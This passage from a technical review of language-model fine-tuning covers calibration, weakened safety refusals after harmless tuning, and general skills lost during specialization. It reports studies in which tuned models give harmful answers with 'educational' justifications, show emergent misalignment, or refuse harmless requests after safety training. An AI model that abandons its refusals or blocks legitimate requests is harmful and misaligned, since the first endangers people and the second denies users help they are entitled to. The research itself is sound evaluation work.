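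The two studies do differ on accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that removing known questions from the training data raised it, while Gekhman and colleagues found known facts more useful than unknown ones. The type of question may explain this, since practice on some science questions can help with others, but learning one isolated fact doesn't help with another. Neither result supports training only on the easiest examples. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, training on facts the model recalled only some of the time gave 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for highly known facts.

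Later tests support the finding about false answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93 percent, then fell to 78 percent as it learned the unknown ones. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at 96 percent. They also penalized the model for moving its predictions away from those of a copy saved after one epoch on known facts. With this penalty, accuracy ended at 91 percent, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without it.

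Kaplan and colleagues also tested why the model lost old facts. Learning facts about invented places with realistic names damaged what the model knew about real places, but learning about places labelled with random identifiers caused almost no damage, even with a million new facts. This counts against the idea that unknown examples simply teach a model to guess, because both sets would teach guessing equally well. It suggests that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

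The loss was smaller with ordinary instruction data. After tuning on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the model won 50.5 percent of comparisons on a test of helpfulness, up from 38.8 percent. But its accuracy on facts it had known well fell from 82.0 to 79.5 percent by the end of training, a drop that the helpfulness score alone would not have revealed.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) extended the test to long answers. They broke the training answers for Qwen3-4B-Base into individual claims, checked which ones the starting model could recall, and varied the share of known claims. They then asked the tuned models for 500 biographies.

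| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Training only on known claims made the model more accurate when it answered, but also much more likely to refuse. Part of the higher accuracy may come from refusing to write about obscure people. All three training sets had the same number of refusals, so that number can't explain the difference, though the answers in the fully known set contained more claims on average.

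Neither later study measured confidence scores, so they don't test whether unknown examples improve calibration. *PRISM* (2026) describes research that suggests the opposite, arguing that imitating answers beyond a model's reliable knowledge can make it reproduce such answers confidently. Measuring ECE in the biography experiment would help resolve the question.

### Confidence scores after fine-tuning

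*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 12 ways of computing confidence, including token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers, in six models tuned on translation, questions about passages, and school mathematics. The paper's measure, which it calls calibration, is closer to discrimination. It tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as answers are removed from least to most confident. A score of 1 means that ranking answers by confidence works as well as ranking them by their true quality, and 0 means that it works no better than chance.

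After fine-tuning, this score was worse in 112 of 216 combinations and better in 104. Of these changes, 43 drops and 47 gains were statistically significant. The even split may be partly an artefact, because the paper may not have reversed some scores for which a high value means low confidence. Entropy is one such score, and once reversed it should normally improve together with token probability. In all 18 pairs of model and dataset, however, the results for average token probability and average token entropy moved in opposite directions, usually by almost the same amount. Average token probability, which needs no reversal, became a better guide in 13 of the 18 pairs. Four of the five declines were on school mathematics.

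The starting models also often failed to attempt the task, so their confidence may have meant little. Between the first epoch and the final model, 110 combinations got worse, but only two of the changes were statistically significant. Individual answers give clearer evidence of overconfidence. When Llama 3.1 8B learned to answer questions about passages, token probability rose while quality fell on 51 percent of the test questions, and the reverse happened on 12 percent.

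Full post-training has a more consistent effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the raw and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. When both versions received the same plain prompt, instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The increase in ECE ranged from about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. Adding the markup that separates a user's messages from the assistant's replies raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

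Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether an answer was true. On average, the models were 16 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Putting the answer in the user's message therefore gives a better confidence estimate without further training.

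Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found the same gap between raw and post-trained models on questions without answer options. In checkpoints of Olmo 2, each kind of post-training they examined made calibration worse. These comparisons involve much more training than a light fine-tune, and often reinforcement learning too. They matter here mainly because a developer who tunes a finished assistant usually starts with a model that is already overconfident.

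### Temperature scaling and its limits

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. A model gives each option i a score zᵢ, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number τ before converting them to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

A τ above 1 makes the probabilities more even. The developer chooses the τ that best fits a set of labelled answers. If a model gives one of two options a probability of 0.95 but is right only 75 percent of the time, a τ of about 2.7 lowers the 0.95 to 0.75. The preferred option stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. With two options, the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same too, so temperature scaling can't repair discrimination.

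It can work very well when the labelled answers come from the same source as the test questions. Tan and colleagues report that it cut ECE from 0.173 to 0.023 for Llama 3.1 8B on the TriviaQA quiz.

The same τ may be wrong on other inputs. Suppose that on an easier set of questions, the model in the example is right 95 percent of the time when its confidence is 0.95. It needs no correction there, but the τ of 2.7 lowers its confidence to 0.75, which is 0.20 below its accuracy. On a harder set where it is right half the time, the same correction still leaves it overconfident by 0.25.

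In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues tuned Llama 3 8B on medical questions with written answers, chose τ on the same kind of data, and tested the model on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling raised ECE from 6.9 to 58.6 points. The model was right 73.6 percent of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most about 26 points of that error, and the scaling must have made the model far too unsure. ARC-Challenge differs from the tuning data in answer format as well as subject, since it asks for a single letter. When the tuning data and the test were both multiple-choice, temperature scaling usually helped a little. For example, after tuning on OpenBookQA, it lowered ECE on psychology questions from 23.4 to 21.3 points.

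Low ECE on familiar data is therefore weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs, and this isn't specific to temperature scaling. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes another correction that worked well in-distribution but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when the mathematics dataset changed. Labels can also cause errors. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that fitting τ to a single correct label per item leaves small models miscalibrated where human annotators disagree.

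In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the dependence on one dataset by changing the model itself. They train it on the task with a loss that also makes its predictions on separate inputs less concentrated. They report good calibration, especially on unfamiliar data. Too much of this adjustment would make the model underconfident, so the task loss has to counterbalance it.

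Fine-tuning can also teach calibration directly. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence that matches its measured accuracy reduced its overconfidence.

A developer who has the raw pretrained model can use it to estimate confidence without labels. Tan and colleagues had the post-trained model write the answer, then used the average probability that the raw model gave to the answer's tokens as the confidence estimate. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031, almost as low as temperature scaling achieved with labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it cut ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246, while temperature scaling with labels from that dataset reached 0.046.

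## What this means for safety training

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless data can weaken these refusals. Fine-tuning meant to strengthen refusals can make models worse at reasoning or lead them to refuse harmless requests. A developer who tests only what the training was supposed to change will miss these problems.

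### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave early evidence that ordinary data can weaken refusals. They fine-tuned two already aligned assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on either Alpaca or Dolly, a similar public dataset. They then gave the models 330 requests that broke the providers' usage policies and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. After tuning on Alpaca, the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect on both.

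Mixing safety examples into the training data helped only partly. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate was 21.8 percent with 250 safety examples and 22.1 percent with 1,000, both about four times the starting rate.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on two newer models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained LoRA adapters on 14,624 examples from Alpaca or Dolly for five epochs, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They then measured the share of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled. That share rose substantially for both models after training on either dataset.

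It is unclear how much of this rise was a loss of safeguards. The paper describes the two models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the raw pretrained versions. A raw model may fail to fulfil a harmful request because it follows instructions poorly, in which case training on instructions would raise its score without removing any safeguard. The results of Qi and colleagues don't have this problem.

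Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. The score worsened much less, and with the Dolly questions it improved after one epoch. This suggests that the unfamiliar answers, rather than LoRA or the training process, cause most of the damage. The doubt about the starting model applies here too, because a raw model's own answers would not teach it to follow instructions.

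GPT-4o-mini fulfilled fewer unsafe requests after the researchers tuned it through OpenAI's own service. They suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during tuning or when the model responds, so this result can't isolate the effect of the training data.

### How much safety scores vary

In the most extreme case, after the same four epochs on Dolly, Llama fulfilled 73 percent of the unsafe requests with one random seed and 82 percent with another. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores, because the model samples its responses at random. These scores generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. One tuned model criticized the user for an abusive request in one test and wrote the abuse in another.

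The variation wasn't large enough to hide the overall rise in harmfulness, but it could easily decide a comparison between two similar training methods.

A count of refusals may also overstate the danger, because a weak model can comply with a harmful request and still produce something almost harmless. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of responses to requests for hate speech. Mistral's responses became more toxic with tuning, while Llama's average toxicity changed less, even as it fulfilled more requests.

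### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe while improving its other abilities. Ren and colleagues sent harmful requests to the three models from their long mathematics training, and all three gave harmful answers substantially more often than before the training. Safety fell much less when they trained on the same problems and final solutions without the exploratory reasoning, so that reasoning must account for the difference.

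Before training, the models often gave short refusals. Afterwards, they tended to give a warning, then a justification such as "for educational purposes", then an answer. An automatic search found such justifications in 6.3 percent of responses before training, 31.0 percent after training without written reasoning, and 67.3 percent after training with it. Checkpoints with more justifications also gave more harmful answers. This doesn't prove that the justifications caused the answers, because longer responses leave more room for both.

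Ren and colleagues started from raw pretrained models, which had no separate safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for a finished assistant, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. (This team is separate from the Huang-led teams behind the merchant and programming studies.) The assistant gave harmful answers to 16.7 percent of 1,000 test questions. Three reasoning models that other developers had built from it gave harmful answers to 29.5, 50.7 and 60.4 percent. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) examines the problem in smaller Qwen assistants, using 10,000 reasoning examples with no harmful content.

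Emergent misalignment is a different problem, in which training on a narrow kind of bad conduct changes a model's behavior broadly. Fraser and colleagues describe an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly on unrelated questions. This model generalized from bad conduct in its training data, whereas the models in the cases above became less likely to refuse after training on harmless data. Losing or hiding an old habit wouldn't explain the broader bad behavior, and a test that only counts refusals could miss it.

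### When safety data damage other skills

A small safety dataset can undo the gains from reasoning training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of s1.1-32B, the least safe of the three reasoning models, for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. In one dataset, DirectRefusal, every response was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. The other dataset was a sample from SafeChain, whose responses contain long reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

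| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After reasoning training, then DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on short refusals removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than the original assistant. One of the mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so its score is noisy, but accuracy also fell on MATH500, which has 500 problems, from 91.6 to 48.8 percent.

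The unfamiliar wording of the safety data may be part of the cause. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 rewrite the safety responses in its own words before they trained it on them. They used three datasets of about 1,000 examples each. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8 percent on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3 percent of harmful requests.

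| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

Rewriting helped a lot with two of the datasets but only slightly with STAR-1. Even with rewritten data, the model lost 9 to 16 points.

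Some of the measured loss probably comes from format rather than reasoning. In this study, the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 60.4 percent on GSM8K, at least 15 points below the scores Morris and colleagues list for it, so the test setup seems to miss correct answers. Xie and colleagues also found that the DirectRefusal model's mathematics answers shared little wording with the untuned model's, which they attribute to stock safety phrases from the training data. A model that answers a problem with such a phrase gets no credit, even if it could still solve the problem.

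Using fewer examples reduces the harm to reasoning but doesn't eliminate it. When Xie and colleagues increased the number of DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6 to 16.4 percent. These figures are rough, since accuracy was 29.0 percent in another of their experiments with what appears to be the same 600-example setting.

Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can make a model refuse harmful requests, but it may then refuse harmless ones too. Xie and colleagues measured this with XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. The table gives percentages.

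| Safety data | Examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 | 100.0 |
| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3 | 51.8 |
| | 1,000 | 99.5 | 49.8 |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| | 1,000 | 98.4 | 49.2 |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4 | 43.8 |
| | 959 | 98.4 | 81.2 |

Training on the full R1-ACT dataset gave the best results on harmless requests, probably because the dataset includes some harmless requests, along with reasoning about whether each request is harmful. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests, so the model trained on them never saw a request it should answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a resulting mistake, in which a model tuned on STAR-1 refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

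The loss of ability can also be small. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse in a more supportive way lowered its MMLU score by about 4 points and raised its HellaSwag score by about 3.

### Safety training that costs less

Restricting the update to a small LoRA add-on can protect a model's reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal. LoRA, even at rank 1, the smallest possible, made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept their reasoning close to its starting level.

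They explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an existing skill grows roughly as

damage ∝ (LoRA rank − rank the new task needs) / dimension of the existing skill

The formula applies when the LoRA rank is larger than the new task needs. If refusing needs only rank 1, a rank-5 LoRA has four unnecessary dimensions. It should do a tenth as much damage to a skill with 400 dimensions as to one with 40. Xue and Mirzasoleiman argue that reasoning has a high dimension and refusing a low one. Consistent with this, LoRA was no longer effective when they gave safety training to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, whose existing skill they take to be simpler. They tested the tuned models on harmful requests and reasoning, so their results don't show whether the models also refused harmless requests.

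LoRA also has to train the model enough to change its behaviour. When Xie and colleagues used LoRA to train a model on the original DirectRefusal responses, its reasoning was unharmed, but it apparently learned almost nothing, scoring exactly the same as the untuned model on all three safety tests. Using LoRA with rewritten responses raised the share of safe answers to 98.7 percent, and reasoning accuracy was 59.2 percent, slightly above its starting level.

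Another approach is to train the model on responses that it writes during training. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, had the current model write a response y to each request. They gave a frozen copy of the starting model the same request and an extra instruction, which told it to refuse harmful requests or to help with harmless ones. Training then brought the current model's predictions closer to those of the frozen copy by reducing

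loss = Σₜ KL( p(next token | instruction, request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ₀) ‖ p(next token | request, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ) )

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the current ones. In practice, they combined this with the KL divergence in the opposite direction. The loss is close to zero wherever the two sets of predictions already agree, so training mainly changes the tokens where the safety instruction makes a difference.

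They compared this method with training on SafeChain's responses, which a stronger model wrote, and with training on a fixed set of the model's own safe responses. The table shows average percentages across five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training responses | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 54.1 | 0.3 | 68.3 |
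| Written by a stronger model | 41.3 | 1.8 | 63.8 |
| The model's own, fixed in advance | 17.2 | 17.7 | 64.8 |
| The model's own, written during training | 12.5 | 11.3 | 67.9 |

On average, writing the responses during training almost eliminated the loss of reasoning, although the smallest model still lost nearly 4 points. More than half of the 3-point advantage over fixed responses came from one short programming test, HumanEval, so the advantage may be smaller on other tasks. The increase in refusals of harmless requests comes from WildBenign, one of the study's two tests of this kind. It is a real drawback that someone who looked only at harmful answers and reasoning would miss. The training used a large set of requests, so the results don't show how well the method works with only a few hundred.

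The method is a form of self-distillation, which Kim and colleagues found can damage reasoning when the informed copy sees the solution. A safety instruction doesn't reveal the solution to a mathematics problem, which may be why this version did less harm. *PolicyAlign* (2026) also uses self-distillation, but the extra information is a written safety policy. It reports fewer harmful answers, with fewer unnecessary refusals and less loss of general ability than other training methods.

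The order of training can matter too. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes models that learned to refuse both dangerous questions and questions they couldn't answer. Teaching the safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability, while teaching them second preserved it.

### Whether a safety result carries over

Safeguards are learned behaviour, so light training can hide them. A safety result therefore holds only for the weights that someone tested.

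The claim that safeguards are learned behaviour is well supported for refusals, since training can both weaken and restore them. But a product can also have safeguards outside the model, such as software that filters requests and responses, and the GPT-4o-mini result may reflect these. The argument therefore applies to the model's own behaviour, and a product may be safer than the model it uses.

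There is good evidence that harmless training can weaken refusals, but weaker evidence that the model keeps the underlying ability to refuse. Zheng and colleagues restored a chat model's refusals with ten examples, and Xie and colleagues see their ten-example result as similar to spurious forgetting. But refusals are nearly identical, so ten examples may teach the model to refuse anew rather than recover an ability it still had.

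The effect on harmless requests helps distinguish these explanations. After ten STAR-1 examples, the model responded safely to 98 percent of harmful requests but also refused about 70 percent of the harmless ones in XSTest. Much of its apparent recovery was therefore a general tendency to refuse. It still answered some harmless requests, so it could partly distinguish them from harmful ones. How to repair the model depends on whether fine-tuning hid the refusals or erased them, but the old safety score no longer applies in either case.

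Refusals may also be more fragile than other skills. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes safety training as "shallow" because it mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model, where a safety instruction changed predictions most in the first 10 tokens and much less after 30. The pattern may depend on the training method, since *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a design that spreads the change over a longer assessment of the request. These measurements show where in a response the safeguard acts, not how easily later training removes it.

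Within the same training run, other skills can decline more than refusal of unsafe requests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tuned seven assistants on legal and medical data and measured changes in many abilities. After training on pairs of better and worse legal answers, refusal of unsafe requests fell by 1.1 percent in Qwen models and 7.1 percent in Llama models. Llama's reasoning fell by only 1.2 percent, but performance in other languages fell by about 9 percent in the affected models. The mathematics training by Jin and colleagues also reduced instruction following more than safety.

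Other skills can also return after seeming to disappear. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that some models recovered their mathematics after training that taught only an answer format. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model refuse more. Thede and colleagues found that Gemma models became 55 percent less willing to attempt tasks with missing information after supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples. The evidence therefore doesn't show that refusals are uniquely easy to lose, but even a small drop can matter more for refusals than for other skills if the failures are dangerous.

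The argument is a good reason to test a model's safety again after fine-tuning, but not to assume the model has become unsafe. The result from before fine-tuning is still useful evidence, especially when the training answers resemble what the model would have written. But repeated tests by Fraser and colleagues show that even results for the same weights vary with chance and the sampling settings. The argument is also a reason to repeat ability tests after safety training. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal run, which took about ten minutes on eight processors, roughly halved the model's reasoning accuracy.

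## Specializing a model for one narrow task

A company that tunes a model for a single job can accept some loss in skills the job doesn't need, but the size of that loss varies widely. *TARS* (2026) describes a small vision-language model tuned to tell apart similar animals, such as species of squirrel or damselfly. Its score on a general test of image understanding fell by at most 2 points, from 77.5. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a much larger loss in fine-tuned language models, which dropped 33.2 points on average in general capabilities.

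Even a narrow task can depend on general skills. That paper gives the example of a prompt that asks for the solution to a mathematics problem in lowercase letters only. A model that has become better at mathematics but worse at following instructions will still fail this task.

### Four customer tasks

The most detailed study of this kind of specialization comes from Baseten, a company that tunes models for its customers. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained models on four customer tasks, which they call security, leasing, support and docs. Most runs used 5,000 examples and a model with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and a few used models with up to 235 billion.

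To study repeated passes, they trained separate copies of three smaller models for one, two, four and eight epochs. They tracked validation loss (loss on examples kept out of training) and scores on the customer's own test and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Measure | By about two epochs | From two to eight epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | reaches its minimum | rises in every case, by 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks |
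| Customer's test | well above the starting model on three of the four tasks | holds or rises |
| Instruction-following | below the starting model | falls further in about half the cases |

The steepest decline came from full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B on the support task. Its IFEval score was 0.73 after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, compared with about 0.78 for the untuned 8-billion-parameter models. Nearly nine tenths of the drop in this case came after the second epoch, whereas O'Neill and colleagues conclude that most of the erosion comes from fine-tuning at all and that extra epochs only deepen it.

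Training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than the same amount of training on 5,000 repeated ones in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average. Even with 15,000 examples, the loss was usually lowest after two epochs. Repetition made the models worse at following instructions, but their scores on the customers' tests held up, which is consistent with the finding that repetition helps raw models learn long reasoning.

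O'Neill and colleagues also tested each tuned model on the other three tasks. Scores on the trained task rose by 0.32 to 0.66 for docs, support and security, but hardly at all for leasing, which the starting models already did well. Scores on every other task fell by 0.05 to 0.44, with the largest drops on leasing. These are averages after eight epochs, so they probably overstate the drops after the two epochs that the study recommends. The drops also matter only if one model has to do several of the tasks, not if a company tunes a separate copy for each.

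### What validation loss can and can't show

Validation loss was a useful guide to task score when O'Neill and colleagues held the starting model, dataset and type of fine-tuning fixed. They compared 220 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that differed in learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per training step). The rank correlation between validation loss and task score ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a better score.

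In other comparisons, lower loss did not go with better task performance. Untuned Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks, but did worse on the customers' tests. With more epochs, loss got worse while task scores stayed about the same. A developer who relied on validation loss could therefore choose the wrong model family, or stop training earlier than the task required.

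Validation loss is also a poor guide to general skills. O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs on support, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decaying one. The validation losses were nearly equal, at 0.13 and 0.14, but the constant rate gave a lower task score and an IFEval score of 0.15, compared with 0.39 for the decaying rate. This is a single pair of runs, but the gap in instruction-following is large.

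The study can't show how often fine-tuning fails, because it counted only runs that beat their starting model on validation loss. This rule excluded 38 of the 1,008 planned runs in the main experiment, all LoRA runs at the highest learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues also left four tuned models that met the rule out of the comparison between loss and task score, because too many of their answers never ended.

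The training data also made high scores more likely, because every answer in it had passed the same customer's test that O'Neill and colleagues used to score the tuned models. For each example, a model drafted an answer, an evaluator explained what was wrong with it, and the model revised it until it passed. A company that trains on replies written by many different employees, some of them careless, may see a much smaller gain. The IFEval results are more independent, since nobody built the data to pass that test.

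### Choosing a learning rate for retention

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, give stronger evidence about the learning rate. They tuned Qwen2.5-7B for two epochs on chemistry questions, software tool use, or US bar exam questions, trying many combinations of learning rate and batch size. They then measured how the model's average score changed across nine general abilities, including mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests.

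They compared the settings that gave the best score on the new task with settings chosen by a rule that limits forgetting:

choose the settings with the largest task gain, provided that the general drop ≤ ε

Here ε is the largest loss of general ability that the developer will accept. The table shows results in percentage points.

| Task | Task gain, best settings for the task | General drop with those settings | Task gain with ε = 2 |
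|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 36.8 | 8.5 | 34.6 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 25.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 |

For chemistry, the rule reduced the task gain by about 2 points and the general loss by 7 points. For the bar exam, it reduced the task gain by more than two thirds, so a gentler setting doesn't always preserve most of the gain. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, likewise found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the general loss at similar task performance. But none of the methods they tried, including LoRA and averaging the old and new weights, removed the trade-off completely.

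During training, neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the harmful settings from the others. Joshi and colleagues also found that at a harmful learning rate the damage began early, so training for fewer epochs would not have prevented it. A developer therefore has to measure general abilities directly for several settings. The group proposes a search that starts with a small batch size and moves to a lower learning rate whenever general abilities drop by more than 2 points, and to a higher one otherwise. With four runs per task instead of 21, the search found the best settings for two of the tasks and came within 3 points of the best combined result on the third.

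In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) help explain why large steps do more harm. They tuned four models with about a billion parameters each at different learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. The models tuned at higher rates lost more general ability, and their internal features rotated further from those of the starting model.

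When Rofin and colleagues varied the step size, the features' rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step, while the improvement in loss grew more slowly. Taking larger steps therefore lowers the loss by a given amount sooner, but rotates the features more in total. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 0.010 and rotates the features by 1 unit, and a step twice as large lowers it by 0.016 and rotates them by 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.16 then takes 16 small steps, which rotate the features by 16 units, or 10 large steps, which rotate them by 20.

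Training with a low learning rate takes longer. *Forgetting in Language Models* finds that halving the rate roughly doubles the steps needed to reach the same loss, and that below some point a lower rate brings no further benefit.

In the Baseten study, O'Neill and colleagues recommend a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 for all the model sizes they tested because it gave close to the lowest validation loss on the trained task. Joshi and colleagues warn against choosing a learning rate this way. A lower rate might have prevented some of the loss in instruction-following, perhaps with little effect on the task, but the study of repeated epochs didn't include one.

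### Whether LoRA protects other skills

Biderman and colleagues gave LoRA its reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning, and some later evidence supports that reputation. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes BERT models trained on several classification tasks in turn. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 19.9 percent with full fine-tuning and 0.6 percent with LoRA. But LoRA models also learned less, and their final average accuracy was 59.5 percent, versus 64.5 percent with full fine-tuning.

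*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA usually forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, so learning less doesn't explain the whole difference. How well LoRA protects earlier skills also depends on its rank. When Biderman and colleagues tuned on mathematics, the average score on their tests of earlier skills ended at 0.567 with rank-256 LoRA and 0.559 with full fine-tuning, so LoRA gave almost no protection at that rank.

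The strongest objection concerns how these comparisons set the learning rate. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tuned Llama-2-7B on mathematics at a range of rates and saved copies during training. For every LoRA copy, they found a fully fine-tuned copy that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. They reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result when they compared copies only at the rate that was best for learning mathematics. So LoRA can forget less than full fine-tuning at the usual settings, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate does better than both.

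*Forgetting in Language Models* describes a small model in which LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. Both methods used the same very low learning rate, which weakens this evidence against LoRA because LoRA normally needs a much higher rate. In the Baseten study, LoRA's best learning rate was typically about 33 times that of full fine-tuning. With both methods at their best rates, LoRA achieved a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement in validation loss after one epoch, and the two lost similar amounts of instruction-following ability as the number of epochs increased.

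LoRA can also do serious damage with very little data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA add-ons, with less than 0.5 percent as many parameters as the models themselves, for four Qwen2.5 assistants. Each add-on was trained on 1,000 examples of one task, such as simplifying text or writing headlines. Averaged over five tasks and all four models, the score on six general tests fell by 15.4 points. The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, lost 20.9 points and ended slightly below the untuned 1.5-billion-parameter model. The experiment shows that LoRA isn't safe by default, but it doesn't show whether LoRA is worse than full fine-tuning, which wasn't tested.

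The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may also matter. Liu and colleagues found that a model forgets least when fine-tuning uses the same optimizer as pretraining. O'Neill and colleagues compared the common optimizer AdamW with a newer one, Muon, for full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B. The task scores were about equal, but Muon's IFEval score was higher on all four datasets, by 0.09 on average. The two results seem to conflict, because Qwen3-8B was probably not pretrained with Muon. Liu and colleagues knew of no suitable open model of about that size that had been. Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, which could partly explain its higher IFEval scores.

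LoRA keeps the original weights frozen, so a company can attach the add-on for one kind of request and use the original model for everything else. This prevents losses on other tasks, but the specialized model can still lose general skills that its own task needs.

### Mixing in general data

Another way to protect general skills is to keep practising them. Riemer and colleagues added one passage of ordinary web text for every task example and trained the model to predict it, as in pretraining. They also tried a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

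loss = ordinary fine-tuning loss + β × KL(new predictions ‖ starting predictions)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the average change in points. The task score measures how closely an answer matches the reference answer, and started at about 81.

| Training | General tests | Trained task |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | −15.4 | +2.5 |
| With web text | −5.4 | +2.4 |
| With a weak penalty (β = 0.001) | −8.4 | +2.7 |
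| With web text and the weak penalty | −2.8 | +2.6 |
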